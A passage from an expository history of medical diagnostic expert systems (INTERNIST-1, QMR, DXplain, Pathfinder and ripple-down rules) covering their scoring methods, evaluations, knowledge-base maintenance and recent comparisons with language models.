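| 1 | Disease is a rare cause: +4 | Rare in the disease: −1 | Usually unimportant: −2 |
| 2 | Disease causes a substantial minority of instances: +10 | In a substantial minority of cases: −4 | Can often be ignored: −6 |
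| 3 | Disease is the most common cause: +20 | In about half of cases: −7 | Medium importance: −10 |
| 4 | Disease is the overwhelming cause: +40 | In most cases: −15 | Can rarely be disregarded: −20 |
| 5 | Finding proves the disease: +80 | In essentially all cases: −30 | Must be explained: −40 |

The 1982 paper includes the full profile for alcoholic hepatitis, liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking. A hypothetical patient has spider angiomata (spider-shaped clusters of blood vessels in the skin), jaundice, a fever, and a blood level of the liver enzyme SGOT between 120 and 400. A biopsy shows Mallory bodies, clumps of damaged protein in liver cells. The patient has a normal appetite, although most people with the disease lose theirs, and also has a finding of import 3 that is not in the profile.

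| Finding | Number used | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Spider angiomata | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| SGOT 120 to 400 | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Fever | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Mallory bodies | Evoking strength 3 | +20 |
| No loss of appetite | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Unexplained finding | Import 3 | −10 |
| **Total** | | **20** |

The normal appetite costs the diagnosis more points than the enzyme level and the jaundice together bring in.

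### The 90-point lead

A score of 20 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of competing diseases. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the patient's findings than one of them does alone. A heart disease and a liver disease that explain different findings do not compete, because the patient may have both. INTERNIST-1 concludes a diagnosis when the disease has no competitor or outscores the nearest one by at least 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that proves a disease. In the example, the program would conclude alcoholic hepatitis if the nearest competitor scored −70 or less.

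If the lead is smaller, the program prompts for more findings. If the nearest competitor is 46 to 89 points behind, the questions cover findings that strongly suggest the leading disease. If two to four diseases are within 45 points of the top score, the questions cover findings that would separate their scores. If five or more are that close, the questions cover findings whose absence would eliminate some of them. When no useful questions remain, the program lists the candidates in order and leaves the choice to the physician.

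After INTERNIST-1 concluded a diagnosis, it set aside every finding that the disease explained and started again on the rest. Diseases linked to the first diagnosis got a bonus of 20 points times the frequency of the link. The profile for alcoholic hepatitis gave later cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) a frequency of 3, so cirrhosis would start the next round with 60 extra points. Repeating this process let the program diagnose several diseases in one patient, up to eleven by Myers's recollection. But it could not withdraw a conclusion when later evidence contradicted it.

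The scoring also counts some evidence twice, as MYCIN's certainty factors did. People with a high level of conjugated bilirubin, a bile pigment, in their blood usually have bilirubin in their urine too. Each finding has an evoking strength of 2 for alcoholic hepatitis, so together they add 20 points for a single disturbance, as much as the Mallory bodies add. This favors whichever disease is the most common explanation for a set of related findings.

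It was not clear what an evoking strength meant as a probability. In *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, Heckerman and Miller considered two interpretations, one based on the definition and the other on how the program used the number, and designed an experiment to test whether either was valid.

### Nineteen cases from 1969

Miller and colleagues first evaluated INTERNIST-1 systematically on 19 clinicopathological cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, a year from which the team had never run a case. The cases contained 43 major diagnoses. They gave the program only the findings that the journal's expert discussant had seen, then compared its diagnoses with those of the discussants and of the hospital clinicians who had treated the patients.

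| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

On these cases the program performed almost as well as the clinicians but much worse than the discussants. It made seven correct diagnoses that the clinicians or the discussant had missed.

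The team had reviewed 42 cases to find these 19. They rejected the other 23 because each had at least one major diagnosis that was missing from the knowledge base, so the program would have missed it. This selection was reasonable for testing the method, but physicians cannot choose their patients this way. The team estimated that INTERNIST-1 covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a case has three major diagnoses, the chance that the knowledge base contains all of them is about .75 × .75 × .75, or 42%.

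INTERNIST-1 also could not have warned users that it lacked a profile for a disease. Van Ginneken (1999) points out in *Diagnostic Support* that when a disease is absent from the program's list, the user cannot easily tell whether the program rejected it or had no profile for it. A physician who knows enough to check the coverage may not need the program's help. The comparison with physicians was also biased in the program's favor, because they had made their diagnoses in 1969 and the knowledge base drew on another decade of literature. The INTERNIST-1 team judged the program too unreliable for clinical use.

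### Knowledge errors and program errors

Miller and colleagues divided the program's mistakes into knowledge errors and program errors. The knowledge errors included findings missing from a profile, wrong numbers, and no way to describe anatomy or severity. In one case the program could not determine whether a mass pressing on the stomach came from the pancreas or the liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer in a patient with pancreatitis. The program errors included faults in the scoring, an inability to reason about time, and a failure to consider a complicated case as a whole.

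The most frequent error was in the INTERNIST-1 program, which attributed a finding to the wrong disease six times. In one patient, it diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that results from liver failure, and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. Low potassium contributes to the encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium.

The profiles mixed causes with effects, so better code alone would not have prevented this error. The profile for alcoholic hepatitis, for example, lists chronic alcoholism, which leads to the disease, in the same way as jaundice, which results from it. Miller and colleagues wanted to insert intermediate states, such as "abnormal bilirubin metabolism", between diseases and findings. A disease could then explain a finding only if the state that produces the finding was present, and two findings from the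 same state would no longer count as separate evidence.

Pople designed a successor, CADUCEUS, along these lines, which needed a far more detailed knowledge base. Few published articles tried to record how severe a finding was or when it appeared, and there was no common way of doing so. Miller recalls that Myers, who had already spent ten years of his own effort on the profiles, remarked that he did not have another person-century left for the new ones. Myers and Miller kept the old profiles and looked for a different way to use them. Feigenbaum's bottleneck fits this episode better than it fits MYCIN's retirement, because the team knew how it wanted to improve the program but could not put in the work needed to acquire the knowledge.

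Some of the missing detail, such as explicit information about time, may have mattered less than the team thought. In *A temporal analysis of QMR*, Aliferis, Cooper and colleagues (1996) found that the later version of the knowledge base contained a great deal of implicit information about time. The finding "abdomen pain acute", for instance, distinguishes a pain that began today from one that has lasted for months. They also found that treating time in this abbreviated way did not make diagnosis worse.

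### Keeping the profiles current

Omissions did the most harm because the program treated any finding missing from a disease's profile as something the disease could not explain. If a contributor had overlooked massive enlargement of the spleen, for example, the correct diagnosis would lose 40 points in a patient who had it.

Myers therefore made maintenance an almost daily job. He tested each new profile first on an artificial textbook case and then on difficult real ones, and the team stored the cases for later use, about 2,000 over two decades. When the program got a confirmed case wrong, he looked for a gap in the knowledge base, but he changed a profile only if he found published evidence for the change. This kept out the kind of adjustment that MYCIN's developers made to get past its threshold. Every two or three years the team reran all the textbook cases to check that newer entries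 had not made older diagnoses wrong.

If a contributor introduced a new finding in a new profile, somebody also had to check whether it belonged in existing profiles. Profiles of new diseases needed at least two rounds of work. The first profile of Legionnaires' disease, which was identified in 1976–77, relied on scattered case reports, and Myers rebuilt it from scratch in 1980 when larger studies appeared.

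Miller estimates that 1–3% of the known findings for a typical disease change each year. This is slower than the turnover of guideline recommendations, which he attributes to the choice of content, since the findings that an untreated disease causes change over decades or longer, while the best treatment may change within a few years. *Use of the Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Program as a Tool for Medical Education* (Miller and Masarie, 1989) reports about 600 disorders with an average of 85 findings each, or some 51,000 entries. At Miller's rate, roughly 500 to 1,500 of them would still change each year. The team also aimed to review the literature on each disease again every five to ten years, which means 60 to 120 reviews a year. If each took only one week, they would occupy one or two people full time.

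Some profiles need far more updating than others. For *Evaluation of long-term maintenance of a large medical knowledge base* (1995), Giuse, Giuse and Miller asked five physicians who had not built the original knowledge base to update 15 profiles. A review group corrected the physicians' submissions, and the researchers compared the final versions with the old ones. The updates changed 16% of all entries, and up to 95% of the entries in a single profile. The physicians most often changed a frequency or added a finding, and entries for laboratory results changed much more than those for symptoms or examination signs. The main reason for the changes was new evidence in the literature, but the physicians cited articles from as far back as 1944, so some changes may have filled old gaps. Maintainers who divided their effort evenly among the profiles would put too much of it into those that needed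 few changes.

### Reviewing new profiles and recording the evidence

The team also studied how expert review changed draft profiles before they entered the knowledge base. *Medical Knowledge Base Acquisition* (Giuse, Bankowitz and colleagues, 1989) analyzed these changes in the ten newest profiles. According to Miller, such research into how contributors worked and what mistakes they made led to QMR-KAT, an editing program that replaced handwritten spreadsheets starting in 1988.

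For each entry, QMR-KAT recorded the supporting articles, a rating from 1 to 5 of how well each one supported the entry, and the patient counts. If one study found a sign in 15 of 31 patients and others gave similar figures, the program averaged them and suggested a frequency of 3, meaning about half of cases. A later maintainer could see where a number came from and recalculate it when a new study appeared. MYCIN's maintainers had no such record for the age threshold in RULE535. The method works best for frequencies, which can be calculated from counts, and is less useful for explaining an evoking strength that a senior clinician has judged from experience.

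In *Evaluating Consensus Among Physicians in Medical Knowledge Base Construction*, Giuse, Giuse and colleagues (1993) tested whether different people would build the same profile. They gave seven internists the same 109 articles on perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney. All seven selected the same finding 78.6 times more often than chance would predict, and the findings most common in the disease were the most likely to appear in all seven lists. Miller concludes that people with enough clinical expertise and a standard method can be expected to produce the same descriptions. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the study covered only one disease and did not test whether the internists would have found the same literature without the researchers supplying it.

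### The "Greek Oracle"

A consultation with INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes. The physician had to translate the case into the program's exact terms, such as "ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT", type in every finding, and wait while the program worked through the diagnosis. Users also needed an account on a research computer at Stanford, which depended on a government grant.

In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), Miller and his colleague Fred Masarie argued that the problem was more fundamental than speed. They attributed part of the poor acceptance of diagnostic systems to an over-ambitious model in which the physician brings a problem to the computer and waits for its answer. INTERNIST-1 was designed as if physicians could not solve the problem themselves, and it left them to enter data as a "passive observer", in the words quoted by LIMSWiki's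 *INTERNIST I*. Miller observes that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. They are more likely to want help with one part of it.

Quick Medical Reference (QMR) responded to this criticism using the same knowledge base. It ran on personal computers, accepted abbreviations such as "PAI ABD RUQ", and answered limited questions in seconds or minutes. A physician could look up the most common findings in a disease, ask which diseases resemble gout, or have the program critique her own diagnosis. If she entered a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, it ranked 135 possibilities, with subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart lining, at the top. Physicians could still run a full consultation.

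Masarie left the university in 1990 to form a company that sold QMR. First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company a year or two later. Sales eventually faltered, and by 2010 QMR was no longer on the market. Miller suspects that poor training was the reason. At medical meetings, his team had found that physicians expected functions that QMR lacked and overlooked ones it had. A one-hour lecture did not make them productive users, but hands-on sessions with an experienced instructor could. No study compared sales or use with and without such training.

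### DXplain and the competing explanations

DXplain, a similar system developed by the Laboratory of Computer Science at Massachusetts General Hospital, survived. It ranks diseases for a list of findings, explains why each disease was included, and serves as an electronic textbook. It appeared in 1986, and dozens of hospitals were using it almost thirty years later, according to the magazine Proto (2015). Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, describe its knowledge base as having more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings, over four times as many diseases as QMR had in 1989.

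A study from the laboratory that built DXplain tested it on 36 difficult, unpublished cases against two language models from early 2024, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. When the cases included laboratory results, the correct diagnosis was among DXplain's first 25 suggestions in 26 cases (72%), compared with 23 for GPT-4 and 21 for Gemini. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. DXplain's knowledge base happened to contain all 36 diagnoses, so the study did not test gaps in coverage. The language models are also old by now. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) described a newer system that was more accurate than generalist physicians on simulated cases.

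DXplain missed a case of cryoglobulinemia, a disorder of abnormal blood proteins, partly because the disease's profile lacked one laboratory finding. It ranked a torn aorta too low because that profile counted weeks of pain too heavily against the diagnosis. Miller and colleagues had listed both kinds of knowledge error, omissions and wrong numbers, in 1982.

The work of maintaining a knowledge base limits who can run such a system. Van Ginneken argues that research groups rarely have the resources to maintain one beyond an experiment, and that professional organizations should take over the task. Maintenance is a weaker explanation for why physicians made so little use of the systems that did exist. QMR had a large, carefully maintained knowledge base when its sales faltered, and DXplain's developers have maintained a larger one for decades.

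The "Greek Oracle" criticism does not explain QMR's limited adoption either. QMR put the physician in charge and cut the time for many questions from an hour to a few minutes, using essentially the same knowledge. If the old style of consultation had been the main obstacle, QMR should have spread widely. It did get further than INTERNIST-1, which never left the laboratory, but van Ginneken wrote in 1999 that no large diagnostic expert system had yet found widespread use in internal medicine. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, had already accepted that this was true of any single system, but called it misleading because diagnostic programs of many kinds, most of them simple, had become ubiquitous.

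Physicians using QMR still had to re-enter information already in the patient's record, and van Ginneken considered this lack of integration a major impediment. In the 1990s most specialists' records were on paper, and much of the information needed for a diagnosis was in free text that no program could interpret reliably. Simple alerts about laboratory values and prescriptions spread sooner because their data were already in the computer. Physicians also have to decide to open a separate program, and a physician who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to do so. Nobody measured how much each factor contributed, but unlike the other explanations, data entry and poor integration account for the low use of both INTERNIST-1 and QMR.

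The problem persisted in 2025. To run DXplain on their 36 cases, Feldman and colleagues needed six physicians to mark the findings in the text and two more to translate them into the program's vocabulary. Their preliminary work suggests that a language model can do both jobs reliably. To find errors in DXplain's profiles, they also propose asking language models to justify correct diagnoses that the program missed. Other groups have begun drafting disease profiles with language models for clinicians to check.

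## Pathfinder: asking a pathologist for probabilities

Pathfinder was a program for diagnosing lymph-node diseases. Its builders started with evoking strengths like INTERNIST-1's but ended up asking a specialist for thousands of actual probabilities. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began the project in 1983. Bharat Nathwani, a lymph-node pathologist, was the main expert, and David Heckerman did most of the knowledge engineering.

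When a surgeon removes a lymph node, a pathologist examines thin sections of it under a microscope and tells the patient's physician which disease is present. More than 60 are possible, including infections, Hodgkin's disease, other lymphomas, and cancers that have spread from elsewhere. Mistakes were both serious and common. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) reports that prompt treatment of Hodgkin's disease gave a 90% chance of cure, but if a pathologist mistook it for a viral infection, the chance could fall below 20% by the time the patient came back. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in which, for certain diseases, specialists changed up to 65% of the general pathologists' diagnoses.

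### From degrees of support to probabilities

The first version of Pathfinder used rules without any measure of uncertainty. Its questions came in a fixed order, so Nathwani repeatedly had to answer ones that were irrelevant to the diseases still being considered. For the second version, he gave an evoking strength and a frequency for each pair of disease and finding, as INTERNIST-1's contributors had done, but on a continuous scale from 0 to 1.

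The team combined the evoking strengths by a method loosely based on Dempster-Shafer theory, in which a piece of evidence gives some support to a set of possible answers and the rest of the support stays uncommitted. Their simplified version added up support with the formula MYCIN used for positive certainty factors.

Nathwani kept insisting that his frequencies were more reliable than his evoking strengths. The team eventually realized that a frequency was the probability of a finding given a disease, and that they could use Bayes' theorem to calculate the reverse, the probability of a disease given a finding. They switched the program to Bayes' theorem without telling him. After a few cases he said, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

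*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 1988) tested this impression on 24 difficult cases, giving each method the same numbers from Nathwani. The Bayesian method chose the diagnosis that Nathwani's own probabilities favored in 17 cases, and the Dempster-Shafer method did so in 12. A third method, closely related to certainty factors, also did so in 17, but Nathwani rated its lists of probabilities lower. Heckerman calls the Dempster-Shafer method "naive" and the work of novices, so the result counts against that version, not the theory in general. He also dropped two cases in which the Bayesian method had given every disease a probability of zero, which made that method look somewhat better than it was.

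Asking for the probability of a finding given a disease also makes maintenance easier. How often a disease causes a finding is fairly stable, but how strongly the finding suggests the disease depends on how common that disease and the alternative diagnoses are. If a disease becomes more common, as AIDS did in the 1980s, a maintainer who stores probabilities of findings can update just the disease's overall frequency, while one who stores evoking strengths would have to reconsider the strength for every finding of that disease.

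### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a lymph node has either follicular lymphoma, a cancer, or florid follicular hyperplasia, a harmless overgrowth of the follicles (round clusters of immune cells). Before the pathologist looks at a section of the node, the probability of lymphoma is 20%. The section shows closely packed follicles and destroyed sinuses, the channels that carry fluid through the node. In this invented example, each finding occurs in 80% of lymphomas and 20% of hyperplasias.

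If the findings are independent once the disease is known, Bayes' theorem gives

probability of a disease = (prior × probability of finding 1 × probability of finding 2) / (the same product summed over all the diseases)

where the prior is the probability before any findings. The calculation goes as follows:

| | Lymphoma | Hyperplasia | Probability of lymphoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | .20 | .80 | 20% |
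| Multiply by packed follicles | .20 × .80 = .16 | .80 × .20 = .16 | 50% |
| Multiply by destroyed sinuses, if independent | .16 × .80 = .128 | .16 × .20 = .032 | 80% |
| Multiply by destroyed sinuses, given packed follicles | .16 × .90 = .144 | .16 × .90 = .144 | 50% |

The last row shows what happens if packed follicles crush the sinuses in either disease. In this example, sinuses are destroyed in 90% of nodes with packed follicles, in either disease. Without packed follicles, they are destroyed in 40% of lymphomas and 2.5% of hyperplasias. Overall, sinuses are still destroyed in 80% of lymphomas and 20% of hyperplasias, so a pathologist who considered each finding separately would have given the same answers as before. But once she has seen the packed follicles, the destroyed sinuses are no evidence for either disease, and the correct probability of lymphoma is 50%. The program assumes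 the findings are independent, so it counts the follicles twice and reaches 80%.

A Bayesian network avoids this error. It is a diagram with an arrow from the disease to each finding it affects, and arrows between findings that depend on each other even when the disease is known. In the example, an arrow from follicles to sinuses means the expert must estimate the probability of destroyed sinuses separately for lymph nodes with and without packed follicles. Pathfinder's real network included this dependency.

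Each arrow adds questions for the expert. If any finding could depend on any others, 100 yes-or-no findings would have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, and the expert would need to give a probability for nearly all of them in each disease. A network is practical only because most possible arrows are left out, and somebody has to decide which ones.

### Comparing two diseases at a time

Nathwani could not make that decision for the whole field at once. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991), Heckerman recalls asking whether one finding changed the probability of another, and being told, "I've never thought about these two features at the same time before." Each finding helped to separate its own small group of similar diseases, and Nathwani never confused one group with the other. Heckerman therefore designed the similarity network, which divides the work into comparisons that a pathologist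 makes every day:

1. Nathwani drew a link between any two diseases that he or another pathologist was likely to confuse, and continued until a path of links connected every disease to every other.
2. For each link, he imagined that the patient had one of the two diseases and named the findings that would help to tell them apart.
3. He drew arrows between any of those findings that depended on each other.
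4. A program called SimNet merged the small networks. Any finding or arrow in a small network also went into the large one.

For example, Nathwani linked interfollicular and mixed-cellularity Hodgkin's disease. Only three findings help distinguish them: the number of follicles, the state of the sinuses, and the state of the remaining tissue. Most of the small networks were about this size, because similar diseases differ in few ways. The comparisons also reminded him of several findings he had left out of the earlier version.

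If two findings never appear in the same small network, the merged network has no arrow between them. Heckerman proved that the merged network is faithful to the expert's judgments under certain conditions, one of which is that no combination of findings completely rules out a disease. In Pathfinder, some findings do rule out diseases, so Nathwani spent more than eight hours checking the merged network directly, a task he called "quite painful".

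### One answer for several diseases

The finished network needed 74,854 probabilities. To reduce the number of questions, Heckerman had Nathwani partition the diseases, for each finding, into groups in which the finding is equally likely. Nathwani then gave one answer per group. In Heckerman's example of five causes of sore throat, spots on the palate are about equally likely in strep throat and tonsillar cellulitis, and about equally unlikely in mononucleosis, viral pharyngitis and an abscess beside the tonsil, so two answers are enough. If a finding also depends on other findings, the expert makes a partition for each combination of their values.

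Partitions also made Nathwani's probabilities more consistent. He could rarely reproduce a probability to more than one significant figure. When he considered diseases one by one, he gave slightly different probabilities of dead tissue for equally aggressive diseases, and the program treated the differences as evidence. Once he grouped the diseases by aggressiveness, these accidental differences disappeared.

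| | Version assuming independence | Version with dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 60 | 63 |
| Findings | 112 | 108 |
| Probabilities the program needed | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities Nathwani gave | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours defining diseases and findings | 8 | 8 |
| Hours linking similar diseases | – | 3 |
| Hours building the small networks | – | 32 |
| Hours giving probabilities | 35–40 | 39 |

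The second version took 82 hours, or about 80 minutes per disease. An INTERNIST-1 profile took far longer, but it could be traced to published evidence, while Nathwani answered from memory, giving about one probability every ten seconds. The table leaves out testing and refinement. Heckerman credits Nathwani with four months of work on building and evaluating the model.

### Errors in the numbers

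The most harmful error was the careless use of zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies probabilities, so a single zero eliminates a disease however strongly the other findings support it. In early tests, more than 10% of diagnoses were wrong because Nathwani had assigned zero probability to a finding that was unlikely but possible in the correct disease. He had also assessed all the findings for one disease before starting the next, and later found that he much preferred to compare one finding across diseases. He reassessed all the probabilities in that order, paying special attention to rare events.

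Some of the errors came from gaps in his experience. He had said that clusters of a certain immune cell never occurred in most diseases, but then saw small clusters in unexpected places while evaluating the program. He watched for them in his daily work over the next year and then gave better figures.

Specialists disagreed about what vague terms meant before anyone estimated a probability. One called Sternberg-Reed cells (giant cells typical of Hodgkin's disease) "rare" if there were one to five in four square centimeters of tissue, and another allowed up to ten. Four specialists met to agree on definitions, and Nathwani chose the definition when they could not.

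The dependencies also created a maintenance problem. Nathwani judged that cat-scratch disease always causes necrosis (dead tissue), so nobody asked him how often cell nuclei break up in cat-scratch disease without necrosis. If a maintainer later raises the probability of "no necrosis" from zero, the program needs that missing probability, but SimNet did not warn that it was missing. The team knew of this danger and still made several such errors, one of which lowered the program's accuracy in the formal evaluation.

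### Did the dependencies help?

Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, compared the two versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A community pathologist entered the findings. For each case, Nathwani saw her list of findings and the probabilities from both versions, without knowing which was which, and rated how well each matched his own beliefs. The version assuming independence averaged 7.99 out of 10 and the version with dependencies averaged 8.94, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

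Heckerman then examined the 12 cases in which the newer version's rating was higher by more than 1.5 points. The pathologist had entered findings that depended on each other, as in the lymphoma example, in only three of them. In five, the network had helped by making the questions easier to answer. For example, Nathwani could give better figures for the appearance of large cells when he first specified their type, because he no longer had to average over the types in his head. Partitions helped in four cases. In three other cases, the older version's rating was higher by more than 1.5 points.

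The other measure accounted for the harm a wrong diagnosis would do. Nathwani imagined having each disease and receiving each possible wrong diagnosis, and stated what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy again. This risk was measured in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. The older version's diagnoses were worse than the best diagnosis under Nathwani's own probabilities by an average of 340 micromorts per patient, and the newer version's by 16. Nathwani said he would pay $20 per micromort, which made the improvement worth about $6,000 a case, enough to cover the cost of the 40 extra hours of work after three cases.

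This calculation depends on very few patients. The older version agreed with Nathwani's preferred diagnosis in 47 cases and the newer one in 50, so the difference comes from nine cases at most. This difference is also statistically weaker than the difference in ratings, with about an 8% probability of arising by chance.

More seriously, nearly everything in the evaluation depends on one expert. Nathwani supplied the knowledge, the ratings, the standard of correctness and the values for harm, and the community pathologist had recently trained with him. The evaluation shows that the newer version reproduced Nathwani's judgment more closely than the older one did. Heckerman and Nathwani also conclude that the newer version was at least as accurate as the expert, but the test treated the expert as right by definition, and failing to find a significant difference in 53 cases does not establish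 that there was none.

They did not use the true diagnosis as the standard because, in a separate study that did, a nonspecialist's mistakes in recognizing the findings completely hid the difference between the versions. Better probabilities may matter less to a general pathologist than help with seeing what is on the slide. The commercial version, Intellipath, included a videodisc of example images for this purpose. The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling it in 1988, and Heckerman and colleagues report that about 200 pathologists were using it by 1992, with similar systems available for ten other kinds of tissue. Users still had to enter the findings by hand, as with INTERNIST-1, but the alternative for a difficult slide was to send it to a specialist and wait.

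### How precise the probabilities must be

If an expert gives a probability every ten seconds, it matters whether small errors change the diagnosis. Ng and Abramson (1990), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, added random errors to all the probabilities of findings at once and ran the program on 60 classic cases with known diagnoses. The original network got 59 right (98%). Errors with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point reduced its accuracy to 90%.

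A year later, Ng and Abramson published a follow-up that corrected this result. They had originally added errors to every probability, including zeros and ones, so findings that ruled out a disease no longer did so. Some of Pathfinder's other probabilities were around one in a million, and adding half a percentage point makes such a number 5,000 times larger. In the follow-up, they left zeros and ones alone and added the errors to the log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which changes probabilities near 0 or 1 by smaller amounts.

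| Standard deviation of the errors | Correct diagnoses, errors added to the probability | Correct diagnoses, errors added to the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 98% | 98% |
| .005 | 90% | 97% |
| .05 | 71% | 95% |
| .1 | 61% | 96% |
| .25 | 37% | 90% |

Ng and Abramson conclude that slight errors have little effect, which is right for the errors they tested. But the two columns are on different scales, and the errors in the follow-up are small. An error of .25 in the log odds moves a probability of 50% only to 56%, and 1% only to 1.3%. An expert who says 1% when the truth is 2% is off by almost three times as much in the log odds. The study therefore supports using rough estimates for middling probabilities, but does not show that they are safe for rare findings. The arrows alone were not enough, because the program became almost useless when Ng and Abramson replaced the probabilities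 with random numbers.

### Asking a language model instead

Language models can answer thousands of such questions. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) tested four models as substitutes for the expert: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced all four. The models received networks with the arrows already drawn and supplied the probabilities. Combining their answers with data produced better estimates than using the data alone or starting from the assumption that all outcomes were equally likely.

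A simple version of this combination treats the model's answer as if it came from a certain number of imaginary patients. Suppose a hospital has records of two patients with a rare lymphoma, and neither had necrosis. The data alone give necrosis a probability of zero, and zeros like this ruined Pathfinder's early diagnoses. If a language model estimates 30% and the developers give its answer the weight of ten patients, the combined estimate is 3 out of 12, or 25%. Starting from "equally likely" (50%) with the same weight would give 5 out of 12, or 42%. With 20 cases of necrosis among 200 real patients, the model's answer would have little effect, moving the estimate from 10% to 11%.

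Beating an assumption that contains no medical knowledge is a weak test, and it does not show that a model could replace a specialist like Nathwani. A model's answers could also be close to the right ones on average but far off for rare findings, where Pathfinder was most sensitive. Because the study supplied the arrows, it did not test the part of the work that Nathwani could not do without a similarity network.

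## PEIRS and ripple-down rules: pathologists who correct the system as they work

Nathwani found some of Pathfinder's errors only when real cases contradicted his figures. Researchers in Sydney had the same experience with a program called GARVAN-ES1, and they began building knowledge bases by correcting them whenever a real case exposed an error.

GARVAN-ES1 interpreted thyroid blood tests at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research at St Vincent's Hospital. It added a comment to each report to help the patient's general practitioner. According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), it was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use. It started in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year.

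Paul Compton maintained it. In *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research*, Compton (2013) recalls that the knowledge base doubled in size in four years while its accuracy rose from 96% to 99.7%. At 6,000 reports a year, doubling the number of rules reduced wrong comments from about 240 a year to about 18. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites Compton's experience as evidence that a knowledge base may never settle, even when the medical knowledge is stable, because there is always another important change to make.

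### How a rule grows

In *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, Gaines and Compton show this growth in a rule from Compton's later reconstruction of the system. The rule uses three measurements: T3, a thyroid hormone; the free thyroxine index (FTI), which estimates how much of the main thyroid hormone, thyroxine, is available to the body; and TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid and normally rises when thyroid hormone runs short. The rule identifies diagnoses by code number.

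The rule began with two conditions: if T3 and the FTI are low, conclude diagnosis 32. Then a patient arrived who also had a high TSH and needed diagnosis 11. Another had a high TSH but was ill at the time, and needed diagnosis 15. A third was ill and had a note of hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid) but no TSH result, and needed diagnosis 14. If a maintainer had written these exceptions into the original rule, it would have become:

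- T3 is low, and the FTI is low, and TSH is not high, and it is not the case that TSH is missing, hypothyroidism is noted and the patient is ill.

After three patients, the original two conditions have become six. The rule for diagnosis 11 also needs a new condition to exclude ill patients, and the maintainer has to check every other rule that might apply to any of these patients. GARVAN-ES1 eventually had about 650 rules, and its maintainers could add only about two a day.

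### Justifying a conclusion

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, traced the trouble to the way experts explain their decisions. They argue that experts justify a decision and never report how they reached it, and that the justification varies with the context in which someone asks for it. It is accurate and adequate in that context but causes difficulties when an engineer uses it elsewhere.

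If a colleague asks a pathologist why a report suggests an underactive thyroid, she might point to the high TSH. That is a good answer if the alternative is a healthy thyroid. It doesn't rule out a patient who already takes thyroxine and needs a larger dose, but the colleague hadn't raised that possibility. If an engineer turns her answer into the rule "high TSH means an underactive thyroid", the rule leaves out the comparison that made her answer adequate.

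Shadbolt also warned that experts give unreliable reasons, but he treated this as a problem that better questioning could solve. On Compton and Jansen's account, better questioning would not produce a complete rule, because the expert cannot foresee every comparison. "Never" is a strong word for a claim based largely on experience of maintaining one system. The method they built on it needs only the weaker claim that people can tell two concrete situations apart, which Compton emphasized in 2013. The repertory grid relies on the same ability.

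### Correcting a comment

The method is called ripple-down rules. The program begins with a default, usually "no comment", and tests its rules in order until one applies. It then tests only the exceptions to that rule, then the exceptions to whichever exception applies, and so on. The last rule that applied supplies the comment. When the comment is wrong, the correction takes five steps:

1. The pathologist rejects the comment and enters the right one.
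2. The program finds the rule responsible and displays the case that originally prompted somebody to write it.
3. The program lists the differences between that stored case and the new one.
4. The pathologist picks one or more differences that justify the new comment.
5. The program makes them the conditions of a new rule, attaches it to the old rule as an exception, and stores the new case with it.

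In an invented example, the old rule produces the comment "consistent with an underactive thyroid" when TSH is high and the FTI is low. The pathologist rejects it for a new patient, and the program shows her both cases:

| | Stored case | New case |
|---|---|---|
| TSH | High | High |
| FTI | Low | Low |
| Age | 34 | 61 |
| Enlarged thyroid | Yes | No |
| Takes thyroxine | No | Yes |

She picks the thyroxine and enters "thyroxine dose may be too low". A month later, the program gives this new comment for a patient who started treatment only two weeks ago, when TSH has not had time to settle. She corrects it in the same way, and the knowledge base now contains:

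- If TSH is high and the FTI is low: "Consistent with an underactive thyroid."
  - Except if the patient takes thyroxine: "Thyroxine dose may be too low."
    - Except if treatment began less than six weeks ago: "Too early to judge the dose."

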